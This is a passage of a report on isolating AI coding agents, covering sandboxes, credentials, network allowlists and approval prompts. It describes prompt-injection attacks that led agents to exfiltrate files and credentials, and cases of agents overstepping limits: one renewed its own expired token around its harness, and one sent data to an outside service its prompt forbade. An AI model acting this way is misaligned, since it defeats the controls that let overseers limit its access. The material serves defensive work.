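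Google's gVisor reduces the reliance on the shared kernel. It intercepts a container's system calls and handles most of them itself, so an attacker would have to break gVisor first and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. How much this slows the agent depends on its work. Anthropic reports that pure calculation runs at almost full speed and simple system calls take about twice as long. But building software often involves constantly opening and closing files, which Anthropic reports can be 10 to 200 times slower.

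A virtual machine (VM) runs its own kernel, and processor features isolate it from the host, so a flaw in the VM's kernel does not directly expose the host. The VM and host still share the hardware, the hypervisor (the software that runs VMs) and any folders the operator has made available to the VM. A full VM can be slow to start, and the operator has to maintain its operating system. MicroVMs leave out most of the simulated devices an ordinary VM has. One of them, Firecracker, can start in under 125 milliseconds and add less than 5 MiB of memory overhead.

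NVIDIA and Anthropic disagree slightly about the top of this ranking. NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation because agents run arbitrary code by design, and considers gVisor's guarantees different and potentially weaker. Anthropic rates both "excellent" if set up correctly, but adds that a VM is only as safe as its hypervisor and simulated devices. Both companies consider either option stronger than a container that uses the host's kernel directly.

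The start-up times in the table below are Wang and Zheng's approximate figures for particular products.

| Isolation | What commands share with the host | Start-up time | Main upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check in the application | Everything the user can reach | Almost none | Lists of commands |
| Operating-system sandbox | Kernel, and files the rules leave open | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Exceptions for tools that break |
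| Container | Kernel and shared folders | 300 ms (Docker) | Images and security options |
| gVisor | Shared folders, and limited use of the kernel | 200 ms | The same, plus tools that run slowly or fail |
| MicroVM | Hardware, hypervisor and shared folders | 100 ms (Firecracker) | A second operating system |

Firecracker, a microVM, provides the strongest isolation of the options here and starts faster than Docker. Startup time alone is therefore a poor reason to choose an ordinary container over a microVM, although a microVM needs a computer that supports virtualisation.

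### What the delay adds up to

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. If it runs 30 and each waits 0.3 seconds for a new container, the agent spends 9 seconds of every minute waiting, or 15% of the time. With Firecracker's 0.1-second delay, the total wait falls to 3 seconds a minute, and with Sandlock's 0.006-second delay, it falls to 0.18 seconds.

This calculation applies only if every command gets a fresh container. Keeping one container open for the whole session adds the 0.3 seconds only once. But a long-lived sandbox collects downloaded software, saved credentials and code from earlier jobs, all of which an intruder could use. NVIDIA suggests either creating a sandbox for each task and then destroying it, or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly for a VM. It also notes that virtualisation often adds only a modest delay compared with the time spent waiting for the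 model.

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for developers who want a new sandbox for every command. It combines Landlock and seccomp with a small supervising program and needs no administrator rights. The supervisor can tighten the rules during a job, for example by cutting off network access after an agent has installed packages and before it runs tests.

Wang and Zheng measured the delay by running a trivial command 20 times on an ordinary Linux workstation. At the median, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. They then sent 100,000 requests to a Redis database in each of five runs. Sandlock handled about as many requests per second as the database with no sandbox, while Docker handled about 76% as many. Docker was faster for small network exchanges when Sandlock's rules named particular hosts, because Sandlock's supervisor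 then has to handle every outgoing message. A small exchange took 55 microseconds under Sandlock instead of 20, while Docker added no measurable delay. The difference is negligible next to a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

The evidence for Sandlock's speed is better than the evidence for its protection. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted folders, and Sandlock allowed or blocked each action as its rules required. This confirms that the rules work in ordinary use, but nobody tried to defeat them. Sandlock's stated scope excludes kernel flaws, side channels (leaks through indirect signs such as timing), local attackers who already have special privileges, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM when hostile customers share one machine. Wang works for Multikernel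 Technologies, which publishes Sandlock.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses three kinds of isolation for three products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's own servers and keeps files only for the session. Nothing runs on the user's computer, so the barrier mostly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and can't reach the files on the user's machine.

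Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer, where it needs the project's files and a command line to be of much use. It originally required the user's approval for every write, command and network connection. Anthropic later added an operating-system sandbox, built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, that allows reading, limits writing to the workspace and denies network access by default. The sandbox also reduced the number of approval prompts. A process outside the sandbox still determines whether each command runs inside it, and a command can run unsandboxed because of a persuasive prompt injection or because a tired user approves it.

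Cowork, a desktop product for general office work, uses a VM run by the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. From inside the VM, Claude's code can access nothing on the computer except the folder the user has chosen and a folder of Claude's settings. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-write without deletion would block the most common kind of damage in Cyera's collection, but an agent that can write to a file can still ruin its contents.

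In the first version of Cowork, the agent's loop also ran inside the VM, so no outside process had the authority to grant an exception. But if the VM failed to start, Cowork was unusable and Claude couldn't help diagnose the fault. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and kept only code execution inside the VM. It also moved out the connectors installed on the user's machine, partly because they were hard to audit inside the VM. Anthropic considers the security effect of moving the loop minimal, since the VM still limits the code the agent runs, but more software now runs outside the VM than in the original design. Another drawback for companies is that their security software cannot monitor activity inside the VM.

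Anthropic chose between these designs based on how well users can judge what the agent is about to do, with stronger isolation for users who are less able to. A developer can usually read a shell command and recognise a dangerous one. Office workers often can't, and asking them to approve one makes them responsible without giving them much control. They need a boundary that holds even if they approve a dangerous command. Anthropic also considers it a failure to put too many barriers in front of experts, because this slows them down for little benefit.

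The rule is sensible, but it overstates how much protection expertise provides. A developer who approves a request to run the tests has the same problem as the harness, because the visible command reveals little about the programs it will start. Expertise also doesn't help when nobody is watching. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* states that sandboxing only shell commands isn't sufficient for fully unattended work. If the user has switched off the permission prompts, Anthropic advises putting the entire agent program inside a container, a VM or its standalone sandbox software.

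Across the three products, Anthropic found that the established components (hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp) held, while its own additions failed. A proxy it had written let data leave through a permitted address. Anthropic's explanation is that the established components have had to withstand well-resourced attackers since long before AI agents existed. This is one company's record of only a few failures, but the reasoning applies to any new security software.

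Avoiding custom components is not always possible, as Wiesen's work on Windows illustrates. OpenAI considered three ready-made mechanisms:

- AppContainer gives strong isolation, but it is meant for programs that know in advance what they need, whereas a coding agent may call on almost any tool.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable VM, which would have separated Codex from the developer's real files and tools. The Home edition of Windows also lacks it.
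- Integrity labels would have opened the workspace to every low-trust program on the computer, not just to Codex.

OpenAI built its own sandbox from dedicated Windows user accounts, file permissions and firewall rules, with two programs to set it up and launch commands in it. Windows still enforces the restrictions, much as the Linux kernel enforces Sandlock's fixed rules. Anthropic's experience suggests that the new code connecting the established parts deserves the closest testing.

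### Default settings in Codex and Cursor

Many people never change a product's settings, so its defaults often determine how well it isolates an agent. The table compares Codex with Cursor, the coding agent in the PocketOS case, when each runs on the user's own machine. It draws on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *Run Modes*.

| Setting | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Workspace and temporary folders | Workspace and temporary folders |
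| Reading | Almost anywhere on the computer | Almost anywhere on the computer |
| Network access for commands | Off | Common package services and developer sites |
| A command that needs more access | Codex asks the user | A second model reviews it, and may refer it to the user |
| Mechanism on macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Mechanism on Linux | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Landlock, or bubblewrap if Landlock is unavailable |

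Both defaults limit writing much more tightly than reading. NVIDIA recommends, but does not require, blocking reads outside the workspace as well. Since October 2026 Cursor has offered a mode that asks the user first, but the open setting remains the default. Either agent could probably read a stray token like the one at PocketOS if it came across one. Using the token would be harder. Codex would have to ask before contacting Railway. Cursor does not open Railway by default, so the request would go to its reviewing model, which can make mistakes. Cursor made this arrangement its recommended default in May 2026, a month after the PocketOS deletion.

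Codex applies its limits to the programs a command starts, such as test runners and package managers, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. It recommends read-only access in any folder without version control, where a bad edit would be harder to reverse. The cloud version runs in a container on OpenAI's servers. Its set-up phase can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. The system then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the network before the agent starts. Users can turn off the local sandbox, but OpenAI does not allow this in its own deployment of Codex.

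Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Anthropic explains that even when turned on, it covers only shell commands, not the agent's file-editing tools, local connectors or hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments). If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless someone has changed a setting to prevent that. A factory interlock that let a press run when its sensor was missing would not protect the operator, so organisations that rely on this sandbox should change the setting.

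### Common mistakes

A strong barrier is of little use if the operator puts things inside it that the agent shouldn't have access to. The simplest mistake is to give a container or VM access to the user's entire home directory. This is convenient because it includes every file the agent might need, but on developers' computers it usually also includes login keys, cloud credentials and access tokens. The agent can read all of these without escaping the container or VM.

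Making the directory read-only stops the agent from changing the files, but the agent can still read any secrets in them. If the agent can write to the directory, it can alter start-up files that the user's programs later run outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises sharing only the folders a task needs and checking those for secrets, because project settings files often contain passwords. Copying only the source code into the sandbox is safer still.

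Another mistake is to let the agent send commands to the container manager, the program that creates and controls containers on the host. A developer might do this so that the agent can build and test its own containers. Anthropic warns that access to the control channel of Docker's manager effectively gives access to the host. The agent can use the manager, which has more privileges, to act on the host without breaking out of its own container. Exempting every Docker command from an operating-system sandbox carries a similar risk. An agent that needs containers can instead work in a microVM with its own container manager. Anthropic says Docker now offers this setup as a free product called Docker Sandboxes.

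Anthropic made the third mistake, in Claude Code. Coding agents read configuration files from the project they open, and these files can contain commands to run. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's contents take effect before the user had said whether to trust the folder. Someone who opened a stranger's project just to review it could therefore have run the stranger's code. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it doesn't read or act on a project's configuration until the user accepts the folder. It advises other developers to treat such files with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

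The agent can also make a trusted project unsafe by editing these files, which may take effect outside the sandbox the next time someone opens the project. Codex and Cursor therefore protect several of them even inside the workspace. The code editor Zed doesn't let its agent even ask for permission to change the folder that holds a project's version history. But on Linux, Anthropic's standalone sandbox software lists the files to protect when it starts, so the list does not cover a project the agent downloads later. Anthropic advises users to review anything the agent created while running unattended.

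## Limiting its network access, credentials and tools

An agent inside a strong sandbox can still do great damage to other systems if it has credentials they accept. Malhotra (2026), in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, describes such a case from Anthropic, where he works. An agent set out to tidy up a shared computing cluster by deleting running jobs that nobody needed. One step in its selection returned nothing, which removed the filter, so the selection matched every job on the cluster. In 90 seconds the agent deleted about 200 jobs, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. Some were long training jobs that may not have saved their progress.

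The agent was using Malhotra's own token, so the cluster treated each deletion as his. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented this, because the agent needed access to the cluster to do any tidying. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, likewise notes that if an agent needs secrets and internet access for its job, a sandbox won't stop it from leaking the secrets.

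The operator has to choose which tools to offer, which outside addresses the agent may reach, and which credentials to issue and for how long. It makes sense to start with the tools, because a tool the agent doesn't have needs no address or credential.

### Which tools to offer

Brooker considers the choice of tools the simplest way to constrain an agent. Giving an agent access to individual actions is safer than giving it access to whole services. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that searching support tickets, changing records and sending messages outside the company carry different risks, even if one connector offers them all. In the guide's example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and might pay to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but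 nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract.

Malhotra adds a useful criterion, whether anyone would notice if the action were wrong. His team's software can skip a faulty test or bring a skipped test back. If an agent wrongly brings one back, builds fail visibly and a person can easily skip it again. If it wrongly skips one, a bug can reach customers while every check passes. The team therefore lets the agent bring tests back but leaves skipping to the engineer on call, even though the two actions look symmetrical in the software.

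A tool can also change after somebody has approved it. A connector that only reads data today may be able to write it after the next update, so OpenAI advises blocking new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them. Microsoft found that a server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, could expand what it offered without anyone noticing, because the protocol had no way to detect the change. Anthropic considers locally installed tools easier to trust in this respect, because the operator can keep them on one version. It advises trying an unreviewed remote tool on fake data first.

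Withholding a tool achieves nothing if the agent can get the same result another way. Microsoft recently closed a gap that let its agent carry out a blocked action through a different channel. A command line creates many such gaps, especially if it has unrestricted access to the network.

### Which addresses to permit

Egress control means limiting which outside addresses and services an agent may send data to. The strictest common form is an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, with all others blocked.

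While testing an agent that maintains cloud services, Microsoft discovered that it needed to control outbound network traffic. Someone asked the agent to interpret a screenshot. It had no tool for reading images, so it sent the screenshot to a free text-recognition service it found online. Its prompt prohibited this, but the network allowed it. The image was only test data, but the agent could have sent a customer's screenshot to the same unknown company. Microsoft now blocks outbound traffic by default, at a boundary the model cannot change.

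Egress control also matters when the agent is following its user's instructions. In a controlled exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and tricked them into running it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24.

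Repeating a single prompt shows that the model's training gave almost no protection against this trick, but it can't show how often such tricks work in general. Anthropic explains that its defences in the model rely on what the user wants, and here the user gave the instruction. The company thinks a human contractor would have followed the same script. Blocking the outside address or keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't read them would have stopped the leak.

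The prompt was still a risk after the exercise. Staff shared it on Anthropic's internal chat system, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read those messages. Staff then added distinctive text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

In another case, the data left through an address that the allowlist had to include, because Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, can't work without contacting Anthropic's servers. Willison reported in January 2026 that the security firm PromptArmor had found a way to exploit this. In its demonstration, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. Cowork's proxy, the program that relays its network traffic, let the upload through because it checked only the destination.

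Anthropic concluded that each allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because permitting an address permits every function available there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and an entry meant to let Cowork use the model had also allowed it to upload files to any Anthropic account. The same applies to any large service, so an agent that needs GitHub to download code may also be able to publish there.

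Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second check. A proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine now passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic put the check there because its servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another customer's software.

Even a short allowlist needs somebody to check what each address does and who controls it. Willison describes two lists that failed for these reasons. The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site where anyone can set up a page to collect incoming data. Salesforce's agent product trusted an expired web domain, which researchers registered and used to demonstrate a leak of sales data.

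Strict allowlists also make agents less useful. McKerchar notes that an agent can't do open-ended research through one, and that every new integration makes the list more work to maintain. He suggests starting by logging traffic, then adding alerts for large uploads and for connections to newly registered domains. This is easier to introduce than an allowlist, but an alert may arrive only after the data has left the network.

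### Keeping credentials away from the agent

Security guides commonly recommend short-lived credentials, and Microsoft's agent had one. In an early test, its GitHub token expired while it was preparing a code change. The agent studied its own software, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens in its files for reuse.

No attacker was involved, and the agent was trying to finish a legitimate job. But the harness was supposed to decide what access the agent had. When the harness's credential expired, the agent's access should have ended. Instead, the agent obtained a new credential itself and continued with that. A person completed the login, but this didn't prevent the agent from getting around the harness's control.

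Microsoft traced the problem to a layout borrowed from coding assistants, which kept the harness, the credentials and the code the model wrote on one machine. A person usually watches a coding assistant, but this agent often worked alone. Adding more checks to the harness would not have helped, because the agent could have reached them too.

In the redesign, the agent's reasoning and the harness run in a trusted system, while the model's code and tools run in a separate microVM with a narrow connection between them. The tools in the microVM still have to log in to GitHub and other services. Microsoft solved this by having a proxy outside the microVM add the credentials:

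1. A tool asks for a credential in its usual way and receives a stand-in, a string that has no value anywhere else.
2. The tool includes the stand-in when it sends its request.
3. The proxy checks that the stand-in belongs to the current tool call, that the destination and operation are the approved ones, and that nobody has used it before.
4. If every check passes, the proxy replaces the stand-in with a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request.

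A stand-in credential for changing one GitHub repository won't work for another. The real credential never enters the microVM, so the agent can't save it. If the real credential expires, software outside the microVM renews it.

Microsoft's product documentation is less clear about where the credentials go. It describes the proxy attaching them to outgoing requests, as above, but elsewhere describes a separate identity service issuing a short-lived token to the tool's process, which runs inside the sandbox. The difference matters because code in the sandbox might be able to read a token held there, even if it is there only briefly.

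McKerchar warns that a simpler proxy that adds a credential to any request can leak the credential. The agent still writes the request, so an attacker who controls the agent can address it to their own server. Microsoft's check on the destination is meant to prevent this. McKerchar's stricter alternative is a sealed tool. The agent chooses an action, such as listing a firewall's rules, and fills in a few permitted details. A separate process then writes the request, adds the credential and returns only the result.

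The agent can't improvise with a sealed tool, and every new use needs its own definition. McKerchar therefore suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive connections, such as payments and identity management. The tool's permissions still have to be narrow, because an attacker who controls the agent can misuse the tool without seeing its credential.

### How long access should last, and how much it should cover

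Microsoft says the tokens that identify its agent to the Azure cloud last about an hour, and the tokens issued for individual tool calls can be used only once. A one-hour limit helps protect against a thief who finds a token in an old log, but it still leaves an agent enough time to do a lot of damage. At the rate Malhotra's agent was working, it could have deleted 8,000 workloads in an hour.

Giving a token a short lifetime mainly protects against later misuse, such as an agent finding an old token during an unrelated task, as happened at PocketOS. It does little to prevent mistakes made while the token is valid, so the token's permissions must also be limited. Cowork does both by keeping the user's own credentials in the computer's password store and giving the virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for one session. Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's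 own access. Operators also need to know which tokens are still in use because, as OpenAI warns, ending a task may not cancel a token that another service already holds.

Making a credential read-only narrows it further, but the agent can still spread any secrets it reads. Microsoft's agent once found a password or key that a customer had left in a code repository. It quoted the secret in its report and saved it to its memory with a note never to use it. This put the secret in two more places that nobody would check when changing old passwords. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before it reaches the model.

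Some credentials have to remain visible to the agent, particularly on a developer's own computer. For those, Willison recommends accounts with strict spending limits and no access to live systems. Someone could still steal the credentials, but the possible loss would be small.

If an agent that serves a whole team always works with its own broad credentials, a junior user can ask it to do things that the user isn't allowed to do. A user might also save something in the agent's shared memory that later affects an administrator's session. Microsoft uses the role of the person asking to determine which tools, memory and credentials are available before the model starts work. The agent may have less authority than that person, but must never have more.

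### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some combinations of tools need a rule of their own. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three properties in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data

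If an agent can read private data, read content from strangers and send data out, an attacker can use prompt injection to make it collect the private data and send it out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of theft. For example, an agent with no way to send data out could safely read both private files and strangers' emails. Blocking every way out is harder than it sounds, because an agent can also leak data by loading an image from a website or showing the user a link to click.

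A single tool can have all three properties. GitHub's official MCP server, for example, could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes. Willison found that companies usually fixed such problems in their own products by blocking the route for sending data out. They could not protect users who combined tools from different suppliers, so he advised those users to avoid combining the three properties.

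Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in a session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. The properties are processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent must not work on its own. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions or another reliable method must check them.

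| What the agent may do | What the operator must restrict | Meta's example |
|---|---|---|
| Read untrusted input and private data | Changes and outside communication | A travel assistant that asks the user to confirm each booking and payment |
| Read untrusted input, make changes and communicate | Private data and sensitive systems | A research assistant whose browser has none of the user's logins |
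| Use private data, make changes and communicate | Untrusted input | A coding agent that reads only material from trusted authors |

An agent can switch between these arrangements during a session. For example, it could research a topic on the open internet, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Meta requires the switch to be one-way, so that instructions picked up online can't later make the agent send the files out.

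Willison's test covers only data theft, whereas Meta's also covers damage such as deleting records. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed this as an improvement but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to make changes as "safe". He pointed out that an agent with those two properties can do harm even if it has no private data. For example, an attacker could use it to vandalise a public website.

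Both tests cover only attacks that arrive through untrusted content, so an agent can pass them and still do great damage. Malhotra's agent deleted 200 workloads without reading anything from an attacker. In the February exercise at Anthropic, the harmful instructions came through the user, whom an operator would normally trust. Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements the older principle of giving each program only the access it needs.

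The main objection to both rules is that the most useful agents need all three properties. An assistant that manages a person's inbox has to read private mail, open messages from strangers and send replies. McKerchar argues that most of what people want from agents also requires all three, and that trials have failed because the agents were too restricted to be useful. Meta concedes that some popular uses fit its rule poorly, such as background tasks where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

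This objection shows that the rules have drawbacks, but not that the combination is safe. Its safety depends partly on whether models can now resist prompt injection. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, the firm Trajectory Labs attacked Claude Code 720 times, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to Willison, none of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the automatic command reviewer switched on.

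That is a much better result than earlier defences achieved, but even if all 720 attempts were independent, the attacks' true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. Attackers can also adapt to a particular defence. Willison describes a 2025 study by Milad Nasr and colleagues that tested 12 published defences, most of which had let almost no attacks through in their original tests. Using attacks adapted to each defence, the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Willison also doubts that any reviewer could catch a malicious software package if installing it looked like a normal part of the job.

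Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest of the three properties to remove from an agent. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. Hidden instructions can still distort an answer, but they have fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the setting was for people at higher risk and that using it meant giving up some functions.

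### Limits on one refund and on all refunds

An operator must limit the total effect of an agent's actions as well as which actions it can take. Brooker gives code for a policy that lets a customer-service agent use the refund tool only for amounts under $500. He also describes, without code, a stricter policy that allows only one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price.

Suppose a shop has 1,000 orders of $80 each and an attacker gains control of the agent. The most it could refund depends on which rules the gateway enforces:

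| Rules | Most the agent could refund |
|---|---|
| Each refund is under $500 | No limit, because it could refund the same order repeatedly |
| Each refund is under $500, with one per order | Just under $500,000 |
| One refund per order, up to the purchase price | $80,000 |
| The same, with a total of $5,000 a day | $5,000 a day |

In the second row, a $500 limit allows the agent to pay out more than six times what the customers spent. The purchase-price rule prevents that excess, but the shop could still lose all its revenue from those orders. Only the daily total keeps the loss small enough to give someone time to notice.

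Brooker's code is in Cedar, a policy language that evaluates each request separately, so it can't count earlier refunds or add them up. In August 2026, Brooker and two colleagues at Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Dogwood, an extension to Cedar whose rules can check whether something has already happened, count how often it happened or keep a running total (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026).

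Running totals are easy to get wrong when an agent makes several requests at once. In one example InfoQ reports, an agent with a $5,000 limit requests three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, the total is still zero when it checks each request, so all three go through and the agent spends $6,000. If the rule adds up requests, the third would bring the total to $6,000, so the rule blocks it.

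These rules need a reliable record of everything the agent has done, which somebody has to store and protect. Engineers also lose one of Cedar's advantages, because the automated reasoning tools that can analyse ordinary Cedar policies don't work on conditions that depend on history, according to InfoQ.

The total also has to cover the right period and the right agent. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for its hosted version, each total applies to one session and covers at most the previous 24 hours. A new session starts from zero, so an agent with a limit of $5,000 per session could spend $100,000 by opening 20 sessions. The caller also supplies the session's identifier, so if the operator lets the agent choose it, the agent can reset the limit by choosing a new one.

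Malhotra avoids a similar problem by having a proxy attach a fixed identity to everything an agent does. Jobs the agent starts inherit this identity, so the agent can't get a new allowance by changing its name. After the cluster deletions, a neighbouring team also limited how many items of each type anyone could delete per hour in each part of the cluster. The allowance refills over time, so routine tidying doesn't need approval. People can override the limit in exceptional cases, but the override doesn't work in an agent's session. Malhotra estimates that such a limit would have stopped his agent after a few tens of deletions.

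Telling an agent its budget is no substitute for enforcing it. Ramp Labs gave coding agents a running count of the text they had processed and the allowance they had left. In more than 14,000 messages, the agents never mentioned the budget, and their average spending hardly changed. Ramp Labs then graded them on how little they used, which made no visible difference either.

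## Deciding which actions a person must approve

Budgets and allowlists set in advance what an agent may do. They are less useful for an action that can be right in one case and disastrous in another. Deleting a branch (a separate line of work in a code project) may be exactly what the user wanted, or it may destroy a week of a colleague's work. No fixed rule can separate these cases, because the difference depends on what the user meant. With an approval prompt, a person who may know what the user meant allows or refuses the action before it runs.

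An approval prompt helps only if the person reads it, understands what the action would do and is willing to refuse. Each prompt also leaves that person with less attention for the next one, so operators have to choose which actions should require approval.

### Sorting the actions

Operators can sort most actions by whether anyone can undo them, whom they affect, and whether the user asked for them. The deletion at PocketOS was a bad case on every count. Most actions are less clear-cut:

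| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Whom does it affect? | Did the user ask for it? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file in the project | Yes, from the version history | The user | Yes, as part of the task | Let it run and review the result |
| Deleting shared branches after a request to "clean up old branches" | Only if someone has a copy | Colleagues | Perhaps | Ask, and list the branches |
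| Emailing a customer | No | The customer | Only if the user specified the message | Ask, and show the message |
| Posting a company script on a public site to get help with a fault | No, once someone has copied it | The company | No | Refuse |

Claude Code can replace most of its approval prompts with auto mode, in which a second model decides whether a command may run. More than 20 of Anthropic's default rules for this model describe actions to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logging, running code from a stranger's project, or changing jobs that the agent did not create. The rules also treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it, and treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

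An agent should need approval to edit its own permission settings, even though this looks harmless on all three counts. The edit changes one small file on the user's own machine, and the user can reverse it. But until the user notices, later actions may run without any check. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help scientists run computing workflows. The agent may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but it must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because the agent's configuration and the user's start-up files are stored there.

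If people had to approve only irreversible actions, they would see few prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude classified nearly a million tool calls made by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, people would see about 80 prompts per 10,000 actions. The figure is rough because Claude assessed each call without seeing how it combined with others. The calls also date from late 2025 and early 2026, when about half were for software engineering, where people can reverse most mistakes.

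### Commands, plans and finished work

A person can approve each command, approve a plan before the agent starts, or review the work when the agent has finished.

Requiring approval for each command lets a person block any of them before it runs. But a long job may need hundreds of decisions, and the person often can't tell much about a command's effect from its text. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard command for deleting old build files and rebuilding a program. A separate file in the project determines whether the command deletes only those build files or the source code and its history.

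Approving a plan is one decision about the whole job, described in terms the user is likely to understand. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run individual actions. People evidently read plans and object to them. They may reject a safe plan because it is slow or ugly, though, so the higher rate doesn't mean that they catch more dangers. A plan also can't list commands that the agent hasn't come up with yet. A user could sensibly approve "Remove unused test data", and the agent could still do harm later by picking the wrong database.

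Reviewing finished work takes the least attention and suits anything with a version history. For this reason, auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the project without a check. But later review can't undo a message that has already been sent. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a system that holds an agent's file changes in a staging area and shows the agent a summary after each command. In 102 tasks where a tool secretly damaged files, harm remained in 35% of runs, compared with 72% for an agent with no safeguard. On a broader set of tasks, some of which involved leaked credentials, YoloFS did slightly worse than no safeguard, with harm in 21.2% of tasks against 19.7%. YoloFS is designed for a person to review the accumulated changes at the end, but this test left the agent to correct itself, so the results are better evidence about the limits of undoing than about human reviewers.

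As users of Claude Code gain experience, they tend to approve fewer actions in advance and instead watch the agent work. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still supervising, though they may also be attempting harder work, which needs more correction. People can step in when an agent spends an hour on the wrong approach, but PocketOS's agent did its damage in nine seconds, which left little time to intervene.

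These methods suit different actions, so an operator can use all of them in one job. The user might approve the plan, let the agent edit files freely, answer a prompt before the agent does anything irreversible, and read the changes at the end.

### Approval fatigue

Within weeks of launching Claude Code, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts. Its figures from early 2026 showed users approving about 93% of prompts, and by August they were approving 97%.

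A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If only two commands in a thousand are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them. People's settings are stronger evidence. As of June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any code in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

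Putting the agent in a sandbox removes many prompts without removing the protection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without approval, and the user sees a prompt only when a command tries to go outside it. The remaining prompts are also more likely to matter, although Anthropic has not published figures on whether people read them more carefully.

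### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic has also tested directly whether people catch a dangerous command. It paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to work in an environment set up for a coding study. The testers knew they were in a study but weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

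The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews commands, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier approved. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains some of the drop. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the people who had got through 50 prompts may simply have been those who clicked fastest.

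The 17% is in some ways more worrying than the 5%. Testers early in a session had not yet grown tired of prompts, but they still approved five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main explanation. Perhaps they had learned from other software to click through such boxes, did not understand the command, or reasoned that nothing in a test environment could hurt anyone. The study can't separate these explanations, and they call for different remedies. Fewer prompts, for example, would help people who are tired but not people who don't understand the command.

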